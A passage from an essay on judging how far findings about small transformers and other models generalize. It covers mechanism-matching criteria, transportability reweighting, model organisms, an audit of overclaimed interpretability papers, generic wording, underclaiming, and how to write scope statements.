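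*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) points out that artificial datasets are also often flat or sequential, whereas language is hierarchical, with phrases inside phrases. More examples would not add this structure. The paper cites an earlier finding that training on hierarchical formal languages before natural text helps language models generalize. If that is right, adding a hundred more operations to the letter task could produce a network that combines operations well but is still a poor guide to models trained on language.

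Language models have the most varied training, but this variety can hurt their performance, as it did when GPT-5 had to use familiar symbols with new meanings.

### Five ways in which mechanisms can match

To say that a mechanism carried over, researchers must be able to tell whether two networks have the same one. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a team that finds two "noun phrase heads" in a small Pythia model, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so the team would have no reason to expect the same two heads to do this job if it retrained the model from different starting weights. A claim about heads 1 and 2 is therefore useless for any other model, and the team needs a broader one.

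His 2025 paper proposes five ways in which mechanisms might match. He took the idea from neuroscience, where no two brains are identical but researchers can still compare cells by their gene expression, activity or connections. Induction heads do well by this standard.

| Way of matching | What the two models share | Induction heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | The mechanism does the same job | Found in models of various sizes |
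| Training stage | It emerges after a similar amount of training | Similar timing |
| Position | It sits in the same layer or at a similar relative depth | Similar relative depth |
| Relation | It connects to other parts in the same way | Paired with a previous-token head |
| Place in weight space | Its parameters have a similar geometric arrangement | Not studied, as far as Trott knew |

Trott argues that only the first is strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing, but that the others can strengthen the case. Induction heads show why function has to come first. In large models, as in small ones, the heads formed at the same time as the jump in in-context learning. But when Yin and Steinhardt removed them from models with more than a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy barely fell. The match in timing therefore did not establish the larger role that Olsson and colleagues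 had proposed for the heads.

### When and where previous-token heads appear

Trott's experiment on previous-token heads tested two of the five, training stage and position. He ran 36 Pythia models (nine random seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters) on ten English stories at 16 points in training. At each point, he measured the share of attention each head gave to the preceding token.

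In nearly every model, the strongest such head emerged around step 1,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. On average, the curves correlated at 0.99 between models of the same size and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. Curves that start flat and rise once at about the same time will always correlate strongly, so correlations this high are easier to reach than they look.

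The heads' locations were less predictable. In the 14-million-parameter model, they usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, they had only some tendency to form in the middle layers.

The heads also appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and ended up stronger in larger models. Their timing varied less among larger models than among smaller ones. If this holds for other mechanisms, the smallest models, which are the easiest to analyze, are also the least typical.

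Trott acknowledges that he measured where the heads attend but did not intervene on them, so he did not test whether they have the same function in every model.

Trott also answers several objections to the project as a whole. One is that generalization does not matter if interpretability researchers only want to describe individual models. He replies that many of them openly hope to find universal circuits, and that their work would be far less manageable if they had to start again with every model. Another objection is that automatic tools may soon find the circuits in any new model. Trott thinks researchers would still need a theory of how the resulting thousands of circuits resemble each other, and that knowing what makes two models alike is part of understanding them.

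A critic could also call the test too easy, since the heads are very simple and the models are closely related. Trott chose them because if nothing generalized here, there would be little hope elsewhere. That is a fair defense, but it makes success here weak evidence about complex circuits or unrelated models.

Trott responds to the objection that function alone determines whether two circuits are the same. He argues that it is still informative to learn that a circuit emerges earlier in one model than in another, particularly if some other difference between the models predicts it. He largely accepts the practical complaint that most developers don't release multiple seeds or training checkpoints. Existing models are also not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and researchers build them for their own purposes. But Trott points out that a question can be important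 even if it is hard to study.

### Reweighting a result for a new setting

Trott's framework helps researchers describe what two models share, but it doesn't establish what they can infer from those similarities. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, address the problem of inference for experiments in general. They complain that the literature mostly lists threats, meaning reasons why a result might not carry over, and seldom states the assumptions under which it would. They use the term transportability for the question of when researchers can apply a causal result from one population to another.

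In their simplest example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group, and someone wants to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, New York doesn't need its own trial. One can take the effects from Los Angeles and weight them by the ages of New Yorkers:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

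Here $x$ is the treatment, $y$ the outcome and $z$ the age group. The asterisk marks quantities for New York, and $do(x)$ means the researchers assign the treatment instead of observing who takes it.

The same arithmetic works for a model's accuracy. Suppose a language model solves 95% of shallow logic problems and 40% of deep ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores

$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 67.5\%.$$

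If 90% of the problems that people actually bring to it are shallow, its expected score is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 89.5\%.$$

The model is equally capable in both settings, and only the mix of problems has changed.

This prediction assumes that accuracy at each depth stays the same. Suppose the test used artificial sentences, but people ask their questions in natural language, which lowers accuracy to 85% on shallow problems and 35% on deep ones. The true score is then 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%, so the reweighted prediction is 9.5 points too high. Knowing the exact share of deep problems would not correct this error. That would require measuring accuracy at each depth in natural language, and the prediction would then no longer need the artificial test.

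Pearl and Bareinboim show such assumptions in selection diagrams, which are drawings of causes and effects with an extra marker pointing to everything that may work differently in the new setting. In this example, the reweighting formula applies if a marker points only to depth. If natural language may also directly affect whether the model succeeds, a marker points to accuracy too, and the formula no longer applies.

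The groups also have to be the right ones. In another of their examples, researchers don't know people's ages and group them by language skill instead. New Yorkers may be much younger or older than people in Los Angeles with the same language skill, so the treatment may affect them differently even if its effect at each age is identical. An experimenter who grouped logic problems by length could make the same mistake. If nine in ten long problems in an artificial test are deep, the model gets 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 95% = 45.5% of long problems right. In ordinary writing, a problem may be long because it includes a lot of background. If only one in five long problems there is deep, the model gets 84% of them right, nearly twice as many, even though its accuracy at each depth is the same.

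Reweighting is most useful when the same model faces a different mix of problems, as with the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic. It helps little in moving from a small network to a language model, because the architecture, training data and tokens may all differ at once. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that when markers point to everything, no information can pass from one population to the other. Joshi and colleagues recommend transportability as the theory of when interpretability findings generalize, but they still list as an open question whether it can predict which findings will hold after a model is changed.

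### Mice, peas and small networks

Defenders of small models often compare them to the simple organisms biologists study. Mendel worked out basic rules of heredity with peas, whose traits he could count and cross, and medical researchers begin with mice. Similarly, researchers can trace a small network's computation completely and then check which principles also hold in larger ones. In *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, Trott discusses the same argument about animals, that limited data are better than none if researchers generalize carefully. The comparison is a good reason to study small networks, but it doesn't justify assuming that a particular result carries over.

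Biologists have independent evidence about whether a finding in one organism will hold in others. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, describe two kinds, one of which is circumstantial. For example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the giant nerve fiber of a squid to work out how nerve cells fire. Earlier experiments had shown that sodium and potassium had similar effects on cells from frogs, crustaceans and other organisms, which made it likely that the detailed mechanism was also shared.

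The other kind is common ancestry. Biologists expect basic features of heredity in fruit flies to appear in other sexually reproducing species because evolution tends to conserve them. They have also estimated the metabolism of the colossal squid, which they can't study alive, from its smaller relatives.

Levy and Currie contrast organisms with theoretical models, such as Vito Volterra's predator-prey equations. An organism is a specimen of the class under study, whereas Volterra's equations apply to real fish only because he deliberately built in features that real fish populations have. By this distinction, a transformer trained only on modular addition is closer to Volterra's equations than to a mouse. Its designers chose the task and the data, so they must show that language models also have the relevant features. A 14-million-parameter Pythia model trained on ordinary text is more plausibly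 a specimen.

Language models have something like ancestry, since developers reuse architectures and data and often build new models from old ones. But nobody has a theory that predicts which mechanisms this reuse preserves, as evolutionary theory does for heredity. Circumstantial evidence is easier to get. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* argues that inferences from animals to people are more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar. The repeated-sequence test for induction heads provides evidence of this sort, while the gradient descent account has no equivalent test. *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations* disputes Levy and Currie's account and holds that organisms do represent their targets, but it too requires a justified way to translate the organism's properties into the target's.

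Convenience can also bias the choice of specimen. Levy and Currie cite the complaint that laboratory species, chosen partly because they are easy to work with, tend to lack features such as complex life cycles. Attention-only transformers similarly lack the neurons that perform much of the computation in real models.

Biologists also know roughly how often their inferences from animals to people succeed. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments. Among treatments first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, 50% had reached a human study, 40% a randomized trial and 5% regulatory approval. Yet concordance between positive results in animals and in people was 86%, so most of the treatments that never won approval can't simply be cases where the animal results were misleading. The approval rate was 0%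 for mental health disorders, 1% for circulatory diseases and 20% for cancer, though the figures for mental health disorders and cancer come from only 16 and 15 treatments.

Side effects carry over less reliably. *Six decades of evidence* cites an earlier study in which animal tests agreed with human toxicity 71% of the time overall, but only 43% for rodents alone. A researcher can therefore look up how much to trust a result from mice for a given purpose, but cannot yet do so for a result from a two-layer transformer.

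In one respect, AI researchers are better placed than biologists to build such a record. *Six decades of evidence* notes that nobody knows how drugs abandoned after animal tests would have worked in people, so biologists can't count the treatments that these tests wrongly ruled out. AI researchers, however, can test a language model on the problems that a small network failed to solve.

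## How to state and judge the scope of a claim

Readers have no record of how often results from small networks carry over, so they rely heavily on researchers' own statements of how far their findings apply. Studies of scientific writing, in interpretability research and in older fields, suggest that these statements are often broader than the evidence supports.

### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers about the internal workings of models. They rated each claim twice on Judea Pearl's three-level scale, once for the method behind it and once for its wording. This section applies the scale to the cup puzzle.

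| Level | A claim at this level | Typical method | Typical wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | A probe can read the ball's position from layer 3 | Probing | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | Overwriting layer 3 changes the answers on the puzzles tested | Activation patching, ablation | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| Counterfactual | On this puzzle, the model would have answered B if layer 3 had been different | Causal scrubbing, tests of necessity | "encodes", "computes", "*the* circuit" |

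Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next level up. The highest level also includes claims that a component is necessary, or that no other component performs the same function.

The line between the upper two levels is less clear for networks than for people, because a researcher can run a network twice on the same puzzle and change only one thing, while a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. Joshi and colleagues point out that a patch may change how the rest of the network processes its input, so the effect of the patch may partly reflect the patching procedure. They say it is an open question when patching gives a true counterfactual answer.

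Of the 185 claims that could be rated on both scales, 99 (53.5%) had wording rated at a higher level than their method. In 76 cases the difference was one level, typically because researchers patched some activations and wrote that they had found "the circuit". In the other 23 it was two levels, typically because a probe succeeded and researchers wrote that the model "encodes" something. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the mismatch.

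### How far to trust the audit

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made these ratings under human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated all 186 claims using the same instructions. The share they judged too strongly worded ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. In its second set of ratings, Opus 4.5 judged 41.9% too strongly worded, almost 12 percentage points lower than in its first.

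Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the methods, above the threshold of 0.6 they had set in advance, but only 0.56 for the wording. All seven models agreed on the level of the method for 70% of claims, but on the level of the wording for only 34%. Even good agreement would not prove the ratings correct, because models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes.

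The results also depend on the rating rules, which counted hedged phrases such as "may encode" the same as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or the word "the", the rate fell from 53.5% to 47.0%. The verb "encodes" is a bigger problem because the rules put it at the counterfactual level, while the paper's own checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. If all 23 two-level gaps came from this verb, following the checklist would lower the rate to about 41%.

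"Roughly half" is therefore a fair description of one set of ratings, but not a precise estimate. A safer conclusion is that every model rated at least a third of the claims as too strongly worded. The findings themselves may still be correct. In one of the audit's anonymous examples, researchers described their work as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm. Their methods didn't strictly support that wording, but several other groups had replicated the result.

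### Seven common gaps

Joshi and colleagues also list seven ways interpretability claims tend to go beyond their evidence. The table describes each in plain words, with a check that would help to address it.

| What the wording implies | What the researchers found | A useful check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This is the only circuit for the task | One circuit that produces the behavior | Look for different circuits that work equally well |
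| This feature causes the behavior | The feature and the behavior occur together | Change the feature and see whether the behavior changes |
| The model uses this information | A probe can recover the information | Change the activations that the probe reads |
| The mechanism works this way in general | It matters for the inputs tested | Test it on other kinds of input |
| The model represents the concept along one direction | One direction predicts the concept best in this dataset | Train probes on other datasets and compare their directions |
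| The model needs this component | Changing the component can change the output | Remove it and see whether other parts take over |
| These are the model's true features | These features reconstruct the activations well | Find out whether a different set would do so equally well |

Earlier cases showed several of these gaps. Mahale found thousands of acceptable circuits for one task, so calling any one of them "the circuit" is risky. Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket models show that an explanation can fit familiar inputs better than new ones.

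### What readers make of "transformers cannot"

"Transformers cannot plan" has a problem besides its verb. It is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most", so it does not indicate how many members of the category it covers. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, give the example that "mosquitos carry malaria" is true although fewer than 10% of them do, while "ravens are black" covers nearly all ravens. A writer who says that transformers cannot plan may mean three small networks, but a reader may think of every transformer.

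Generics are common in science. DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues examined nearly 1,150 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016 and found generic language in 89% of the research summaries (UC Santa Cruz, 2019). Callanan contrasts a statement about the children in one study with a statement about all children of that age. TheScienceBreaker's *How scientists communicate* reports that such small changes in wording also affected how important readers thought a finding was.

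Experts and laypeople do not interpret generic conclusions in the same way. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees rated conclusions from psychology and medicine on five-point scales. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense or with a hedge. On average, readers rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than the generics for how broadly they applied, and very slightly higher for credibility. Psychologists interpreted generics more narrowly than laypeople did by 0.32 points, and biomedical researchers by 0.48 points. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, but there were too few of them to rule out a difference.

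The past tense may therefore be a signal that mainly specialists notice. Psychologists lowered their ratings for past-tense claims by about half a point more than laypeople did, and an earlier study of lay readers found no difference between the past tense and generics. The journal version of *Generics in science communication* warns that advising authors to use the past tense may not reliably prevent overgeneralization. "The transformer failed" is more accurate than "transformers fail", but naming the specific transformer would probably help more.

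The study also tested ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, whose interpretations of generics were broader than laypeople's by 0.25 and 0.53 points. When asked how best to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the human participants. None of the test sentences were about AI, but how people and chatbots interpret generics is probably not specific to medicine and psychology.

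### Scope statements

In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, the psychologists Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) propose that every empirical paper include a statement of which populations its findings should apply to and why. In psychology, the statement covers the people, the materials, the procedure and the historical period. For symbolic tasks, the equivalents would be the models and their training data, the problems, the prompts or training method, and the date.

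Such a statement, unlike an ordinary list of limitations, commits authors to what counts as a fair test of their finding. If they write that it should hold for all adults, they accept a study of any group of adults as a fair test. If they restrict it to students at similar universities, a failure among retired people does not count against it. SPSP's *guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*, from a society of social psychologists, ask authors to describe the population and discuss why results might vary with the sample's characteristics.

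The medical review by Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee indirectly tests whether admitting limits makes authors more careful. They read 533 articles from four leading journals and checked whether each one extended its results beyond the countries studied. Of the 335 articles that mentioned limits to generalizability, 52% still made at least one such broad claim. The rate for the other 198, calculated from the review's figures, was 56%, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. The count is strict, since a single broad sentence was enough, even if it was hedged. Some of the extensions may have been justified, but only about 10% of the articles with broad claims gave a reason why results might carry over to other countries. Listing limitations near the end of a paper apparently does little to restrain the claims made elsewhere in it.

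Instructions about the claims themselves may work better. Only 12% of articles in *JAMA* contained generics about their results, compared with 77% in *The Lancet*. *JAMA* tells authors to avoid overgeneralization, while *The Lancet* asks them for a general interpretation. This is only a correlation, since the journals also differ in other ways. In the review, articles with generics were not cited significantly more often than those without, so authors have some reason to think modest wording won't reduce their citations.

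In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) makes a similar case for rules about wording in machine learning. On ten public leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one simple test. The model with the higher average might be only negligibly better, lose on too many of the individual tasks, or fall behind once a few datasets were left out. These tests require no new experiments. Oh argues that individual authors can't change the custom on their own and that conferences should set the standard.

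Researchers can also rate the same claim separately for the source setting and the target setting. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* does this for superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. It rates the hypothesis "validated" in small artificial networks but somewhere between "proposed" and "causally suggestive" in real models. Olsson and colleagues had done much the same for induction heads, but some later accounts dropped the distinction. A good scope statement therefore only works if people who cite the paper repeat it.

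None of these remedies address construct validity. A team may specify exactly which models failed a cup puzzle and still call the puzzle a test of "reasoning" without evidence that it is one. Bean and colleagues found that only about half of benchmark articles offered such evidence, which suggests that a scope statement should also justify the name given to the ability.

### Old failures reported as current ones

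Most advice about scope is about exaggerated success. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes the opposite mistake, in which researchers present the failures of old or weak models as failures of the whole technology.

One of his examples concerns SQuAD, a test in which a model answers questions about a passage. In 2017, Jia and Liang altered the passages by automatically adding text that misled models but not people. The best model they studied scored 81 on the original test and 39 and 50 on two altered versions. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 and 77 on the altered versions, making about half as many errors. Yet a prominent paper from 2020 cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

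Analyzing a model takes time, so the latest analyses may cover outdated models. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analyzed pretrained models at a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model with almost the same design scored 96%. A reader who combines the latest reported successes with the latest analyses is therefore comparing different generations of models, and may wrongly conclude that the successes are not real.

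Some tests also guarantee failure. If people write questions for a test and keep only the ones a particular model gets wrong, that model scores zero however good it is. Similar models will also do badly. Such a test can show what kinds of mistakes a model makes, but its score doesn't measure how often the model makes them.

Bowman gives two reasons why underclaiming is harmful. A company that sees a system work well has little reason to trust researchers who insist that the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their justified warnings about bias. Society will also prepare badly for more capable systems if researchers understate what existing ones can do. He considers hype a serious problem too.

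He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. The rule covers only failures because researchers routinely repeat earlier successes with each new generation of models but seldom recheck old failures.

Several of the limit claims in earlier sections would read differently under this rule. BERT was already about four years old when Zhang and colleagues published their results on logic problems. Zhao and colleagues' main model was far weaker than the best available in 2025. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested leading models of their time, but a paper that cites their results today as evidence of what "current" models can do would repeat the error made with SQuAD. Old and small models are often the only ones that researchers have the resources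 to examine closely, and Bowman accepts that good analysis takes time. Even so, a paper can easily give the model's name and date.

### Hedging until nothing is left

An author who fears both errors might write that "transformers may struggle with some forms of generalization". No experiment could contradict this claim, because any failure would support it, and the words "may" and "some" allow for any success.

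Readers notice when a hedged claim says too little. In the 2026 study of generics, hedged conclusions scored 0.14 points lower on credibility than generic ones. One participant wrote of a conclusion with "might" that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all to say that". But the human participants disliked vagueness more than caution. For reporting a significant result, 64% of them preferred the form "this study suggests that", some because it ties the finding to a single study.

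Authors can make a claim more cautious by weakening the verb, which makes the claim harder to refute, or by narrowing the subject, which usually makes it easier to refute. For example, "This four-layer model does no better than guessing at twenty swaps" covers very little, but anyone with the model can check it. Hedging is still appropriate for a prediction about untested models, as long as the author says what result would count against it.

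### Rewriting an overbroad sentence

The invented team from the beginning trained a small transformer to follow a ball under three cups. Suppose its abstract contains this sentence:

> Language models cannot track a changing situation for longer than their training examples did.

The team first needs to name the *models*, replacing "language models" with "five four-layer transformers, each with a different set of random starting weights". It then needs to describe the *training data*, which consisted of 40,000 cup puzzles with one to ten swaps and no other text. Otherwise, a reader could not tell that the models were not trained on any English sentences.

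The *range of the task* also has to change. "A changing situation" might include a chess game or the plot of a novel, but the team tested only cups. "For longer than" implies failure at eleven swaps, but the team tested only ten and twenty. The sentence now becomes two:

> We trained five four-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 cup puzzles with one to ten swaps. They found the ball in 99% of new ten-swap puzzles but in only 34% of twenty-swap puzzles, where guessing would give 33%.

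"Cannot" has disappeared, because five failures under one training method do not prove an impossibility. To make the *kind of evidence* explicit, the team adds:

> We measured only accuracy and did not examine how the models compute their answers.

If the team had also used a probe that could recover the ball's position after ten swaps but not after twenty, that would be evidence of association. The team could report that this probe could no longer decode the position after twenty swaps, but not that the models had "stopped tracking the ball" or that this caused the wrong answers.

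So far the text only describes what happened. Most readers want to know what to expect elsewhere, so the team adds an *expected extension* and a reason for it:

> We expect the same failure in other small transformers trained only on short cup puzzles, because this training never requires a rule that works at every length. We make no prediction about models trained on more varied tasks or about pretrained language models.

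The last sentence leaves out models with more varied training because such training helped small transformers generalize in several earlier studies. The reason matters as much as the prediction, since other researchers can test the reason separately.

Finally, the team names a *result that would refute the extension*:

We would abandon this expectation if similar transformers, trained only on puzzles with up to ten swaps, usually solved at least 90% of puzzles with twenty swaps.

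Another team could try this with a different position encoding. If it succeeded, the prediction would be wrong, but the original measurements would still be valid. A commercial model that solved twenty swaps would not refute the prediction, which did not cover such models. It wouldn't cleanly refute the original sentence either, because nobody outside the company would know how long the puzzles in its training data were.

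The whole statement is too long for an abstract, but a short version can keep the same scope:

> Small transformers trained only on cup puzzles with up to ten swaps solved 99% of new ten-swap puzzles but did no better than chance with twenty. We did not test pretrained language models.

This is 19 words longer than the original sentence. A team that prompts a commercial model instead would have to name the version, the date and the prompt, state whether the model could write out steps before answering, and say that the training data are unknown.

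### Checking whether a paper agrees with itself

A reader can apply the same distinctions to a published paper. It helps to read the methods section before the abstract, because the abstract creates expectations.

1. Write down which models the researchers tested, how large they were, what they had learned from, and which problems they had to solve. Note the release dates of any pretrained models.
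2. Find the main claim in the title and again in the abstract, and replace its subject with the models on the list. "Chain of thought is a mirage" becomes a sentence about networks trained on four-letter strings. If the new sentence would surprise someone who had read only the title, the title is too broad.
3. Compare the verb with the experiment. "Cannot" requires a proof or at least a strong argument that covers every model in question, and "uses" requires an intervention. Check also whether a word such as "reasoning" or "planning" names more than the task required.
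4. Read the limitations and look for anything that contradicts the abstract or the conclusion, as in the Tower of Hanoi and letter-shifting studies.
5. Look for evidence that connects the source setting to the target setting. This could be a test on the target models, or a reason why the differences do not matter. A statement that the results "should" or "naturally" extend is neither.
6. If the claim concerns a failure, apply Bowman's rule and search for the same test on newer models.
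7. Try to describe a result that would show the claim to be false. If no result would, the claim is too vague to rely on.

When a paper's abstract and limitations section disagree about the scope of a claim, the experiments usually support the narrower version. A reader should treat the broader version as a hypothesis, which can still be worth testing. Even when the sections agree, the experiments may not support the claim, since authors may make the same unsupported extension throughout the paper.

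The reader should also check that the paper is the latest version, since authors sometimes correct or soften their claims, as Shojaee and Zhao and their colleagues did. Chatbot summaries are a poor substitute for this procedure. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models summarizing scientific texts replaced qualified claims with generic ones. This removes the words a reader needs to judge a claim's scope.
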